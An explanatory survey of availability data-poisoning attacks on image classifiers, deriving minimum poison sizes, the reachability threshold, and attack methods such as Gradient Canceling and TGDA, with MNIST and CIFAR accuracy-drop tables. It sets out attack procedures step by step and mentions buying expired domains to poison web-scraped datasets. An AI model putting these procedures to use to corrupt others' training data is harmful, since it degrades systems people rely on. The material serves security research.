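# How many poisoned training examples, and from which classes, does it take to degrade a classifier?

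## What is an availability poisoning attack, and how is a poison set measured?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. An availability poisoning attack aims to make the trained model err so often across ordinary inputs that it is no longer worth using. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when the target was software that generates signatures for computer worms. In a 2008 attack on spam filters, the attacker sent spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block mail that people wanted. Most research since then has dealt with image classifiers, and much of the evidence on how large an attack must be comes from small image collections and simple models.

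### A two-class example

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It learns from labeled inputs. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights to lower the loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get further from the labels. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Training uses it to change the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, until the gradient is close to zero. The final weights determine the decision boundary, the line or surface where the model's prediction switches from one class to another.

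*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) uses an artificial problem of this kind, with a red and a blue cloud of 25 points each, centred at −1.5 and +1.5 on the horizontal axis. In a simpler version that can be worked by hand, all the red points are exactly at −1.5 and all the blue ones at +1.5, with labels y = −1 for red and y = +1 for blue. The model has a single weight w and predicts blue whenever wx is positive. With the common logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−wyx)), each example contributes −yx/(1 + e^(wyx)) to the gradient. At w = 0 that is −0.75 per clean example, or −37.5 for all fifty. Training therefore raises w above zero, and the model classifies every point correctly.

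Now an attacker adds points with red labels at x = 4, well inside the blue region. Each contributes +2 to the gradient at w = 0. Eighteen of them contribute 36, which is too little to outweigh the clean data, so w still ends up positive and the model still classifies all fifty clean points correctly. Adding a nineteenth raises the total to 38, which is enough to make retraining end at a negative w, and the model then misclassifies every clean point.

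Real data are more spread out, and real boundaries can shift as well as flip, so errors usually increase gradually. But the mechanism is the same, in that the attacker never changes the weights directly and the victim's own training does the damage. The amount of damage depends on the number of poisoned points, where they lie and which labels they carry. On pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, Biggio and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 100 images and then added one carefully optimised point. In the runs they show, error rose from 2–5% to 15–20%. The training set was tiny, though, and results varied a good deal between random samples.

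### Availability, targeted and backdoor attacks

Poisoning attacks differ in which test inputs they make a classifier get wrong. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, illustrate this with a classifier that separates stop signs from speed-limit signs. An availability attack rotates the decision boundary, so the classifier mistakes stop signs in general for speed-limit signs. A targeted attack leaves the boundary nearly where it was but bends it around one chosen stop sign, so the classifier gets only that sign wrong. A backdoor attack teaches the classifier to respond to a trigger, such as a small patch, so it mistakes a stop sign with the patch for a speed-limit sign but classifies signs without the patch correctly. The backdoor attacker must also control the inputs at test time to add the patch.

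The natural measure of an availability attack is the accuracy drop, which is test accuracy after clean training minus test accuracy after poisoning, in percentage points. It is a poor measure of the other two attacks. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, ran label corruption and backdoors at equal budgets on 8,000 MNIST images. Random false labels on 20% of the images lowered a logistic regression model's accuracy from 90.05% to 83.00%. A backdoor that added a white square to the corner of 20% of the images and labeled them "0" left accuracy at 89.80%, but the model classified 98.84% of other digits with the square as zeros. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) lost less than one point to the same false labels, so the damage from an availability attack depends on the model as well as the budget.

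An attack on one whole class falls between these types. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports that relabelling 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the training labels, made a vehicle classifier label 95.7% of trucks as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the examples, so misclassifying all of them could lower overall accuracy by no more than about three points, and the attack barely counts as an availability attack when judged by overall error.

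"Indiscriminate" and "untargeted" poisoning usually mean the same thing as availability poisoning. But *Beyond Full Poisoning* (Yu and Sakuma, 2025) reserves "availability attack" for imperceptible changes to existing training images, usually all of them, with the number of images unchanged. It uses "indiscriminate poisoning" for attacks that add examples or alter them without limit. NIST uses "availability poisoning" for any poisoning that degrades the model's performance overall. From here on, "availability poisoning" has NIST's broader meaning, and "perturbation attack" refers to the narrower kind.

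### What the attacker may change

An attacker without direct access to the victim's database can often still add examples to it. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) mentions sending corrupted samples to a chatbot or spam filter, or leaving them on the web for a scraper to collect. Lu, Kamath and Yu consider adding examples more realistic than altering existing ones, and most of the theory on the minimum number of poisoned examples needed assumes that the attacker adds them.

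To replace examples, an attacker must control something the victim already relies on. This is plausible because some very large image collections are lists of web addresses, and whoever owns an address decides what a later download will fetch. *SAGE* (2026) cites work showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of such a collection, for instance LAION-400M, by buying expired domains. For 400 million images, that is about 40,000.

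Label flipping changes the labels of training examples but not the inputs. With two classes, each example has only one possible wrong label, but with ten it has nine, and the attacker must choose one deliberately or at random. Perturbation makes small changes to the inputs and keeps the labels. Data owners are interested in perturbation because it could make their published photographs useless for training, but existing methods work well only when they perturb nearly the whole training set.

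In some settings the attacker cannot control the labels. NIST's example is malware detection, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus tools assign the label. Attacks that work within this limit are called clean-label attacks, and they can add examples as well as perturb existing ones. An insider may not need poison. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) only placed 100 chosen examples at the front of MNIST's 60,000, and accuracy after five passes through the data fell from 95.93% to 95.04%. This is a small loss, measured in a single run.

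### The two-level problem

The attacker wants the poison set, meaning all the examples the attacker has added or altered, that leaves the victim with the worst possible model. For an attacker who adds examples, Lu and colleagues write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\max_{D_p} \; L(D_v, w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_w \; L(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, w), \qquad |D_p| = \varepsilon\,|D_{tr}|$$

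Here D_tr is the clean training data, D_p the poison set, L the loss, and D_v a set of clean examples that stand in for future test inputs. In the inner problem, on the right, the victim trains as usual, finding the weights w* that best fit the mixture of clean and poisoned data. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the poison set of the permitted size that makes those weights perform worst on clean inputs. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and anticipates a follower's best response.

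The poison is hard to optimize because it affects the attacker's objective only through w*, the weights produced by an entire training run. To find out whether darkening one pixel of one poisoned image would help, the attacker needs to know how those weights would change in response. The red and blue example took one line of arithmetic because there was one weight and the poison sat at one fixed spot. Biggio and colleagues attacked a support vector machine, whose trained weights obey known equations, so they could calculate how the weights would respond to a small move of the poisoned point. They still had to update the trained solution after every step.

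Even for linear classifiers, the full problem is non-convex, with many local maxima, and *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes it as intractable to solve exactly. The problem is harder for neural networks because the same data can lead to many different final weights and each trial run takes a lot of compute. Cinà and colleagues also point out that the clean training data and the attacker's validation data come from the same distribution, so the victim's training lowers the same loss that the attacker is trying to raise.

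Koh and colleagues avoid part of this problem by choosing the bad model first. They look for weights with high test error but low training error, called the target parameters, and then search for poison that makes training produce them. The attacker no longer has to predict which weights training will produce, but must choose the target parameters, and a poor choice can waste the whole poison budget.

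### What the attacker knows

The formula assumes that the attacker has the clean training data and knows the model and the training procedure. An attacker with complete knowledge of the system is called a white-box attacker. Koh and colleagues also give the attacker the test set, because they hold that a defence should work against an opponent who knows everything. Lu and colleagues withhold the test data, which its owner may well keep private, but give the attacker the rest. They also describe a weaker attacker who has only the training data and can, for instance, flip labels, but they found that existing attacks of this kind often fail against deep networks.

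An attacker without access to the victim model, the model that will train on the poison, usually trains a surrogate model and designs the poison on that. The attacker may also need substitute data. In Yu and Sakuma, the attacker does not know which clean images the victim will mix in, so they set aside some images from the same source as substitutes. This approach works only to the extent that the surrogate and the victim respond alike.

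Accuracy losses from white-box experiments are therefore closer to a worst case than to what to expect in practice. A better attack could still cause larger losses, because the attacks used in these experiments solve the two-level problem only approximately.

### Poison ratio and poison share

Papers commonly state the size of a poison set in one of two ways, and do not always make clear which. The poison ratio, ε, is the number of added poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The poison share, λ, is the poisoned fraction of the whole training set. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, relate them by λ = ε/(1 + ε), so ε = λ/(1 − λ).

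Suppose an attacker adds 3,000 poisoned examples to 100,000 clean ones. The ratio of poisoned to clean examples, ε, is 3%, and the poisoned share of the combined training set is 3,000/103,000, or about 2.91%. The difference is negligible here, but at ε = 1 the attacker adds as many examples as the victim started with, and the poisoned share is one half.

| Clean examples | Poison added | Ratio ε | Share λ |
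|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60,000 | 200 | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 3% | 2.91% |
| 50 (the red and blue example) | 19 | 38% | 27.5% |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 400,000 | 400% | 80% |

The ratio ε has no upper limit, while adding poison can bring the share λ close to 100% but never all the way. Only an attacker who alters existing data can reach λ = 1, and that is the usual setting for perturbation attacks. Yu and Sakuma use "poison ratio" to mean the share of the data with perturbations, so their 80% corresponds to the last row of the table, not to ε = 0.8.

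Label flipping needs the same care, because each flip removes a correct example as well as adding a false one. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiment, flipping 20% of 8,000 labels left 1,600 false and 6,400 true. Poisoning by addition at ε = 20% would keep all 8,000 correct examples and add 1,600 false ones, which would make up 16.7% of the enlarged training set.

Sometimes the denominator is the size of a single class. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives a poison rate of 5% for flipping 56 of the 1,134 labels in the attack class. As a share of the full training split of 1,600 examples, the rate is 3.5%.

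### Class composition

An attacker chooses the class composition of a poison set as well as its size. Class composition is how the set is divided among the class labels and, where labels are false, among the true classes of the inputs. These two divisions can differ completely. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, all 48 poisoned examples came from trucks but were labeled "car", so "poison in the car class" and "poison in the truck class" would both fairly describe the attack, though a reader could easily take them for opposites.

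We can place each poisoned example in a grid with a row for each true class and a column for each label. Clean-label poison lies on the diagonal, where the label matches the class. The truck attack fills one off-diagonal cell. Random label flipping on ten digits spreads poison over all 90 off-diagonal cells. Khan and Abusaqer's backdoor, which gave nine of the digits the label "0", fills nine cells in one column.

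Heavily optimised poison is harder to place in the grid. Biggio and colleagues started with an image of a 7 labelled "1", and as their method adjusted the image, the bottom of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1. Images that an attacker synthesises from scratch have a label but no true class to record.

A poison set's size and composition are easy to vary together by accident. Li and colleagues compared a set of 200 synthetic images, all labeled as one digit, with a set of 2,000 that had 200 for each of the ten digits. The ratio is 0.33% for the first set and 3.33% for the second. Any difference in accuracy could come from the spread across classes, the tenfold increase in number, or both.

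## How many poisoned examples does it take to force a chosen bad model?

An attacker who has chosen target parameters must add poison until those parameters fit the combined clean and poisoned data better than any others. Fixing the target makes the question of how much poison is needed precise enough to have a definite answer.

In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) call such attacks model-targeted and contrast them with objective-driven attacks, which try to maximise the victim's error directly. In a model-targeted attack, the attacker's goal affects only the choice of target model, so the same method can be used to reduce accuracy overall or on one group of inputs.

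### A lower bound from the loss

Take a bad target model θₚ and some better model θ. On the clean data the target has the higher total loss, say by 500. Training will prefer the target only if the poison reverses that difference, which means that the poison's total loss under θ must exceed its total loss under θₚ by at least 500. Now suppose that no possible example has a loss under θ more than 4 higher than its loss under θₚ. Then the attacker needs at least 500/4 = 125 poisoned examples. In general,

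$$|D_p| \;\ge\; \frac{L(\theta_p; D_{tr}) - L(\theta; D_{tr})}{\max_{x,y}\,\big[\ell(\theta; x,y) - \ell(\theta_p; x,y)\big]}$$

where L is the total loss over the clean data and ℓ the loss on a single example. The full version adds terms for regularisation, a penalty on large weights that many training procedures include. With fewer poisons than this, θ would have a lower loss than the target on the mixed data, so training could not end at the target. The argument holds for every θ, so the best bound is the largest one that any alternative model gives.

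Nobody can check every alternative model, so Suya and colleagues check the ones their own attack produces. The attack builds the poison set one example at a time. In each round they train a model on the clean data plus the poison so far, search for the example whose loss under that model most exceeds its loss under the target model, and add it to the set. They calculate a value for the bound from each of these models and keep the highest. For convex losses with suitable regularisation, they proved that the trained model converges to the target as the poison set grows.

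The experiments used linear support vector machines with two classes. The Dogfish dataset consists of features that a pretrained network extracted from photographs of dogs and fish. The bounds below are for the models the attack produced, which were close to the intended ones.

| Dataset | Clean examples | Intended test error | Poison used | Lower bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 5% | 1,737 | 874 |
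| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 10% | 5,458 | 3,850 |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 15% | 6,192 | 4,904 |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 10% | 32 | 15 |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 20% | 89 | 45 |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 30% | 169 | 83 |

On Adult, a set of census records, each target model misclassified one cluster of low-income people. The attack used 12–16% more poison than the lower bound, so it was close to the best possible. On Dogfish it used about twice the bound, which means either the attack used more poison than necessary or the bound was loose. Suya and colleagues suspect the attack was inefficient, because the bound peaked partway through and further rounds did not raise it. I would not give that argument much weight, since all the alternative models came from the path of a single attack.

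They give no bound for logistic regression. The bound's denominator has to be the true maximum of the loss difference, but with logistic loss that difference can have several peaks, so a search may stop at one that isn't the highest. The denominator would then be too small and the bound too high, possibly higher than the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs.

### The reachability threshold

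In their 2023 work on model-targeted attacks, Lu and colleagues found a bound for logistic regression that needs no search at all. They start from the gradient. Training can come to rest at weights w only if the gradient of the loss on the mixed data is zero there. Write g(μ) for the average gradient of the clean examples at w, and g(ν) for the average gradient of the poisoned ones. With ε poisons per clean example, the two must cancel:

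$$g(\mu) + \varepsilon\, g(\nu) = 0$$

This is one equation for every weight in the model. Taking the inner product with w (multiplying each equation by its weight and adding them all up) leaves a single condition:

$$\langle w, g(\mu)\rangle + \varepsilon\,\langle w, g(\nu)\rangle = 0$$

The first term measures how much the clean loss would fall if w were scaled down slightly. It is usually positive for a bad model, which is confidently wrong about many clean examples and would have a lower loss if it were less confident. The poisoned examples must then push equally hard toward larger weights.

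The influence of one poisoned example depends on its margin under the target model, t = y⟨w, x⟩, which is positive when the target predicts the example's label. With logistic loss, the example contributes −t/(1 + eᵗ) to the inner product.

If t is negative, the contribution is positive, and the poison only adds to the pressure to shrink the weights. If t is large and positive, the target already fits the poison so well that the gradient is almost zero. The strongest useful push comes in between. Setting the derivative of t/(1 + eᵗ) to zero gives

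$$(t-1)\,e^{\,t-1} = \frac{1}{e}$$

Lambert's W function is defined for equations of this form: W(z) is the number u for which ueᵘ = z. The best margin is therefore t = 1 + W(1/e) ≈ 1.28. Putting this back into t/(1 + eᵗ) gives a push of exactly W(1/e) ≈ 0.28. No choice of input or label can beat that. The poison set as a whole can push with at most ε × 0.28, and if this is less than ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ the gradients cannot cancel. The smallest workable ratio is the reachability threshold:

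$$\tau = \max\left\{\frac{\langle w, g(\mu)\rangle}{W(1/e)},\; 0\right\}$$

Suppose the inner product of the target weights with the clean gradient is 0.05. Then τ = 0.05/0.2785 ≈ 0.18, so with 10,000 clean examples, an attacker needs about 1,800 poisoned ones. No set of 1,000 poisoned examples would work. The calculation takes one pass through the clean data and no training.

For a linear model with two classes and unrestricted inputs, τ is also enough. The attacker can put all the poison on the line through the origin in the direction of g(μ) and adjust its distance from the origin so that it cancels the clean gradient in every coordinate. When the inner product is zero or negative, τ is zero and any amount of poison can work, but a very small poison set then needs very large inputs, at a distance that grows roughly as 1/ε. Koh and colleagues had already shown that two distinct points often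 suffice, but the attacker may have to repeat them many times, so this does not reduce the number of poisoned examples.

This threshold is closely related to the loss bound. If there is no regularisation and θ in the loss bound is the target with every weight scaled down by a tiny fraction, the bound becomes τ times the number of clean examples.

An older result has a similar form. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, calculated how many examples a teacher needs to make a learner learn an exact set of target weights when there are no other data. In that case, only regularisation moves the learner away from the target. For a support vector machine without a bias term, the number of examples is the regularisation strength times the squared length of the target weights, rounded up. For logistic regression, it is that product divided by the largest push one example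 can supply, again rounded up. If the product is 5, the support vector machine needs 5 examples and logistic regression needs 18.

### Why least-squares regression has no threshold

In least-squares regression, the model predicts a number, and its loss is half the squared error. An example with prediction t and label y contributes t(t − y) to the inner product. The attacker can choose any y, so this contribution has no lower bound. With t = 1 and y = 1,000, for example, one poisoned example contributes −999. Lu and colleagues therefore conclude that any poisoning ratio above zero can produce any target weights.

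They checked this on artificial two-dimensional data. The attack reached the target at every ratio they tried, though the poisoned points ended up farther from the clean data when there were fewer of them. Liu and Zhu likewise find that, without a bias term, one example is enough to teach ridge regression (regularised least squares) any nonzero weights.

A classifier is harder to force than a regression because its labels come from a fixed list and its loss flattens out once the model fits an example well. Both the logistic loss and the hinge loss of a support vector machine limit the useful push from one example, and for the hinge loss the limit is 1. We therefore can't infer much about how many poisoned examples a classifier can withstand from evidence that a few extreme points can wreck a regression.

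### More classes, and neural networks

With c classes the model has a matrix of weights, V, and produces one score per class. Using cross-entropy, the standard multi-class version of the logistic loss, Lu and colleagues derive

$$\tau(c) = \max\left\{\frac{\langle V, G(\mu)\rangle}{W\!\left(\frac{c-1}{e}\right)},\; 0\right\}$$

where G(μ) is the average clean gradient in matrix form. The largest push is about 1.10 for ten classes and 3.15 for 200. A poison achieves it when all the wrong classes have equal scores, at the right distance below the labeled class. More classes mean more wrong scores for a single example to push down, so each poison can do more and the threshold falls.

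*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, prints the denominator as W(c − 1/e), which looks like a misplaced bracket. For two classes this gives about 0.76, while the 2023 formula gives the correct value of 0.28 derived above.

Xu and colleagues instead use the threshold to score how hard it is to make a model misclassify one chosen image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they compared the easiest and hardest wrong labels for images of each class. Average τ was lower for the easier label in eight of the ten classes, but the spread within each group was generally larger than the difference between the averages, so τ is at best a rough guide for single images. The bracket does not affect the comparison, because every score has the same denominator.

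Even for a linear model, τ(c) is a weaker result than the two-class threshold. Reaching the target requires every entry of a matrix to cancel, but the formula for τ(c) uses only the sum of the diagonal entries, which can be zero when other entries are not. So the target is unreachable below τ(c) and may still be unreachable above it.

Neural networks add further obstacles. The theorem covers only the gradient of the last layer, which is a linear classifier on features computed by the earlier layers. The same poison must also cancel the gradients of all the earlier weights, and there may be no image that produces the features the attacker wants. Even if every gradient is zero at the chosen weights, training may not end there. Logistic regression has a convex loss, so any weights with zero gradient minimize the loss, but a network can have many points with zero gradient, and a new training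 run may end at a different one.

In their experiments, Lu and colleagues used the two-class value, τ(2), even for models with 10 and 200 classes. They found it a much better indicator of when attacks succeeded than the proper values for those models. The proper values are very cautious because they are much smaller, about a quarter of τ(2) for 10 classes and an eleventh for 200.

This is a reasonable choice for prediction, but the resulting threshold is no longer a proven minimum. A ten-class target with τ(2) = 1 has a proven minimum ratio of only about 0.25, and the theory does not rule the target out at ratios between 0.25 and 1. For example, they calculated a τ of 2.33 for a ten-class logistic regression model that their 2022 attack had produced at a ratio of 1. If 2.33 were a true minimum, training at a ratio of 1 could not have produced the model unless it had stopped well short of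 convergence. The ten-class formula gives about 0.59, which is consistent with how the model was produced. The thresholds for multi-class models in this work are best read as rules of thumb.

### Choosing the target parameters

The theory takes the bad model as given, but the attacker still has to find one. To do this, Lu and colleagues borrow a method from *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which studied the effects of changing a trained network's weights directly. This is called parameter corruption and involves no poisoned data or retraining.

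Sun and colleagues look for the change of a given size that raises the loss most. For small changes, the rise in loss is approximately the inner product of the change with the gradient. If the limit r applies to the overall length of the change, the best choice is to step straight up the gradient:

$$\hat a = r\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

A random change of the same length does far less damage, because in a space with millions of dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. When each weight of a ResNet-34 could change by at most 0.001, the gradient method lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.3% to 36.1%. Random changes of that size had no noticeable effect.

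The advantage is less clear for larger changes. Lu and colleagues compared random and gradient-based changes on MNIST models, allowing changes in proportion to the size of the weights. At 10%, random changes lowered a small convolutional network's accuracy by 27 points, while gradient-based changes lowered it by less than half a point. At 100%, the gradient method was slightly ahead. The order can reverse probably because the formula relies on an approximation that holds only near the starting weights.

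Allowing a larger change gives a more damaging target but also a higher threshold τ. Lu and colleagues therefore prepare several targets with different limits on the change and discard those whose threshold exceeds the poison budget. They run the attack on each remaining target at a poisoning ratio near its threshold, and keep the targets for which the attack's loss falls below a tenth of its starting value. From these they pick the target with the largest drop in validation accuracy.

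Parameter corruption may not be the best source of targets, because it looks for weights with a high loss on clean data, and a target with a higher clean loss takes more poisoned examples to reach. Suya and colleagues conclude from their convergence theorem that, for a given goal, the attacker should prefer a target with a low loss on clean data. The ideal target misclassifies many examples, but each with low confidence.

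### Gradient Canceling

With a target in hand, the attacker needs actual examples whose gradients cancel those of the clean data. Lu and colleagues do this with an attack they call Gradient Canceling, a refinement of an earlier attack by Koh and colleagues. It minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert g(\mu) + \varepsilon\, g(\nu)\big\rVert^2$$

which is zero exactly when the target weights are a resting point of training. The steps are:

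1. Compute the average gradient of the clean data at the target weights. This happens once, since neither the data nor the target will change.
2. Draw a random sample of clean training examples, as many as the budget allows, to serve as the initial poison.
3. Compute the average gradient of the poison at the target weights, and add ε times this to the clean gradient.
4. Adjust the inputs of the poisoned examples in the direction that makes the length of the sum smaller. In the experiments the labels stay fixed.
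5. If the inputs must obey limits, such as a range of pixel values, move any that break them back inside.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, for 1,000 rounds in the experiments.

The attacker retrains the victim model only at the end, to check whether the poison worked. Suya and colleagues' attack trains a new model for every poisoned example it adds, but the attacker does not have to choose the number of examples beforehand.

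Gradient Canceling can fail even when a solution exists, because adjusting the pixels of a fixed number of images is generally not a convex problem and the search can stall. A failed run on its own is therefore weak evidence that the target model was impossible to reach.

### Experiments above and below the threshold

The clearest test uses the logical function OR. Its four possible inputs are the corners of a square, and Lu and colleagues copied each one 50 times with a little random noise, for 200 examples in all. Logistic regression classifies them perfectly. Lu and colleagues then chose a grid of target weights that each misclassify every example, computed τ for each, and ran Gradient Canceling at several ratios ε. The attack took accuracy from 100% to 0% when ε was at least τ, but not when it was lower.

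Lu and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 artificial ten-feature examples drawn from Gaussian distributions, and on MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7. Once ε passed τ, the poisoned models lost about as much accuracy as the target models. But the attack tended to need more poison than τ in higher dimensions. Since the theorem guarantees that τ is enough for a two-class linear model, the need for more must come from the search or from limits on the inputs, and the researchers mainly blame the search.

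Their best test below the threshold uses three training points and a target with τ ≈ 0.67. At a ratio of 0.52, Gradient Canceling never brought the gradient to zero, whatever step size they tried. When they divided the target weights by 1.1, τ fell to about 0.51, just below the ratio, and the attack succeeded immediately. A poor search is therefore unlikely to explain the earlier failures, since the two tasks were almost identical apart from this change in τ.

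On full ten-class MNIST, they fixed the ratio at 1 and chose increasingly extreme targets. When τ was above 1, the gradient levelled off above zero, at a higher value for larger τ. This happened with logistic regression and two small neural networks. It is weaker evidence than the three-point test because it applies two-class thresholds to ten classes, and because the attack failed to reach some targets that the theory does not rule out.

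### One set of weights, not one level of accuracy

Dividing the weights by 1.1 changed the threshold but left every prediction the same. A two-class linear model predicts from the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, and dividing w by a positive number does not change that sign. It only lowers the model's confidence, and a less confident bad model takes fewer poisoned examples to produce.

The red and blue example, with its single weight w, makes the point starkly. Every negative w misclassifies all 50 clean points. The formula gives these thresholds:

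| Target weight w | Clean points misclassified | τ | Fewest poisons | Position where a red-labeled poison pushes hardest |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −1 | 50 | 4.40 | 221 | 1.28 |
| −0.1 | 50 | 0.29 | 15 | 12.8 |
| −0.01 | 50 | 0.027 | 2 | 128 |

All three targets have zero accuracy, but reaching one takes a hundred times more poison than reaching another. As w approaches zero from below, τ also approaches zero. A single red-labeled point at x = 100 would be enough to make training end at a negative weight. The attacker in the original example needed nineteen points only because they were all at x = 4.

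The same is true of bad linear classifiers in general. When the inputs are unrestricted, shrinking the weights can bring τ arbitrarily close to zero without changing any predictions. So τ can't give a minimum number of poisons for, say, a 20-point accuracy drop. Liu and Zhu found a similar result for teaching. If the teacher only needs to convey the decision boundary and not the exact weights, one example is enough for a support vector machine or logistic regression without a bias term.

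Limits on inputs partly protect real classifiers. A pixel has a minimum and a maximum brightness, so an attacker cannot move an image a hundred times farther out. Under such limits, τ is still a valid lower bound for a two-class linear model, but the true minimum may be much higher. When Lu and colleagues clipped their poison to the range of the clean MNIST images, it did about half as much damage to logistic regression as the unclipped poison at a ratio of 3%.

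Halving the target weights helped the attack on MNIST too. It lowered τ from 1.15 to 0.54 for logistic regression, from 2.48 to 1.41 for a fully connected network, and from 0.98 to 0.42 for a convolutional one. Accuracy also fell further at every ratio Lu and colleagues tested.

An attacker can also do harm without reaching the target. Poison that cancels only part of the clean gradient can still move the trained weights considerably closer to a bad model. At a ratio of 0.03, Gradient Canceling lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on MNIST by 23 points, although the original target's threshold was 1.15 for two classes and about 0.29 for ten.

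## How much accuracy is lost as the poison set grows?

Experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy a victim classifier loses to a poison set of a given size, because the reachability threshold τ applies only to one set of target weights. Most of the measurements below date from 2022 and 2023 and use three image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. A 2024 attack does far more damage with very little poison, but the attacker needs much closer access to the training process.

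### The TGDA attack

Lu and colleagues (2022) tackled the two-level problem directly, without choosing target parameters first. In their attack, Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA), the attacker trains a second neural network that takes in a clean image and its label and outputs a poisoned version of the image with the same label. This network first learns to copy its input, so the poison starts out looking like ordinary data. The attack then alternates between one attacker step that raises the victim's loss on validation data and 20 ordinary training steps by the victim on the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

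The attacker's step has to allow for the victim's response. Write f for the victim's training loss, ℓ for its validation loss, x for the poison and w for the weights. Training ends where the gradient of f with respect to w is zero. If the poison changes slightly, the weights must shift to keep that gradient at zero, and the validation loss then changes at the rate

$$D_x \ell = -\,\nabla_{wx} f \;(\nabla^2_{ww} f)^{-1}\; \nabla_w \ell$$

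The first factor is the push that a change in the poison gives to the weights. The inverse matrix in the middle converts that push into a distance moved, and the last factor is the effect of the weights on the validation loss. For a neural network, the matrix is too large to invert, so the attack approximates the product with an iterative method that never forms the full matrix. The attack depends on anticipating the victim's response. When Lu and colleagues kept the victim's weights fixed during the attack, logistic regression lost only 0.05 points of accuracy, compared with 2.79 otherwise.

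TGDA generates the whole poison set at once, so a larger set takes no longer to make. At a poison ratio of 3%, it took 75 hours to attack a small convolutional network on MNIST and lowered the network's accuracy by 1.11 points. An older method that builds its poison one example at a time took 2,153 hours and lowered accuracy by 0.09 points.

Plain label flipping hurt neural networks even less. At a poisoning ratio of 3%, logistic regression lost 1.52 points of accuracy, while the two MNIST networks lost 0.05 and 0.01 and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 lost 0.16. At 100%, the MNIST networks still lost only 0.1 and 0.07 points. A fixed rule changed each digit y to 10 − y, which leaves every five correctly labeled, so a better choice of false labels might have done more damage.

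### Losses at ratios of 3%, 10% and 100%

A year later, Lu and colleagues compared TGDA with Gradient Canceling and with gradient matching, a method first designed for targeted attacks. Gradient matching uses a reversed loss, which is low when the model gets clean examples wrong. The attacker adjusts the poison until the gradient of the ordinary loss on it points in the same direction as the gradient of the reversed loss. Training on the poison then pushes the model toward misclassifying clean examples, but the attacker doesn't control which parameters the model ends up with.

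The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points. The first three models classify MNIST digits, ResNet-18 classifies CIFAR-10 and ResNet-34 classifies TinyImageNet.

| Model | Attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | TGDA | 2.79 | 4.01 | 8.97 |
| | Gradient matching | 3.33 | 8.14 | 12.13 |
| | Gradient Canceling | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
| Fully connected network | TGDA | 1.50 | – | 5.49 |
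| | Gradient matching | 2.82 | 3.71 | 4.03 |
| | Gradient Canceling | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 |
| Convolutional network | TGDA | 1.11 | 1.31 | 4.76 |
| | Gradient matching | 2.01 | 3.80 | 6.94 |
| | Gradient Canceling | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| ResNet-18 | TGDA | 5.54 | 6.28 | 17.21 |
| | Gradient matching | 6.01 | 7.62 | 9.80 |
| | Gradient Canceling | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
| ResNet-34 | TGDA | 4.42 | 6.52 | 14.33 |
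| | Gradient matching | 5.53 | 7.72 | 10.85 |
| | Gradient Canceling | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 |

Gradient Canceling does most of its damage at small poison ratios. On the two ResNets, a ratio of 3% causes two-thirds to three-quarters of the accuracy drop seen at 100%. The MNIST models degrade a little more slowly, but at 10% their drop is at least four-fifths of the drop at 100%. ResNet-18 loses 13.73 points at 3%, and raising the ratio from 10% to 100% lowers its accuracy by less than two points.

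TGDA, by contrast, does more than half of its damage after the poison ratio passes 10%, in every case where the table has a figure for 10%. On ResNet-18, it does well under half as much damage as Gradient Canceling at a ratio of 3%, but nearly as much at 100%. So the steep early rise in damage depends on the attack.

The Gradient Canceling curve flattens at the end because the attack steers training toward one bad model, and once training gets close to that model, more poison of the same kind reduces accuracy only slightly further. The curve therefore depends on the target model. With the halved target weights described earlier, the accuracy drop for logistic regression at 3% poison rose from 22.97 to 44.11 points.

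The choice of target probably also explains most of Gradient Canceling's advantage over TGDA. Lu and colleagues separately ran Gradient Canceling with the poisoned models that TGDA had produced at a ratio of 100% as its targets. At a ratio of 3%, the three MNIST models lost 2.66, 1.39 and 0.98 points, slightly less than they had lost under TGDA itself at 3%.

### Damage below the threshold

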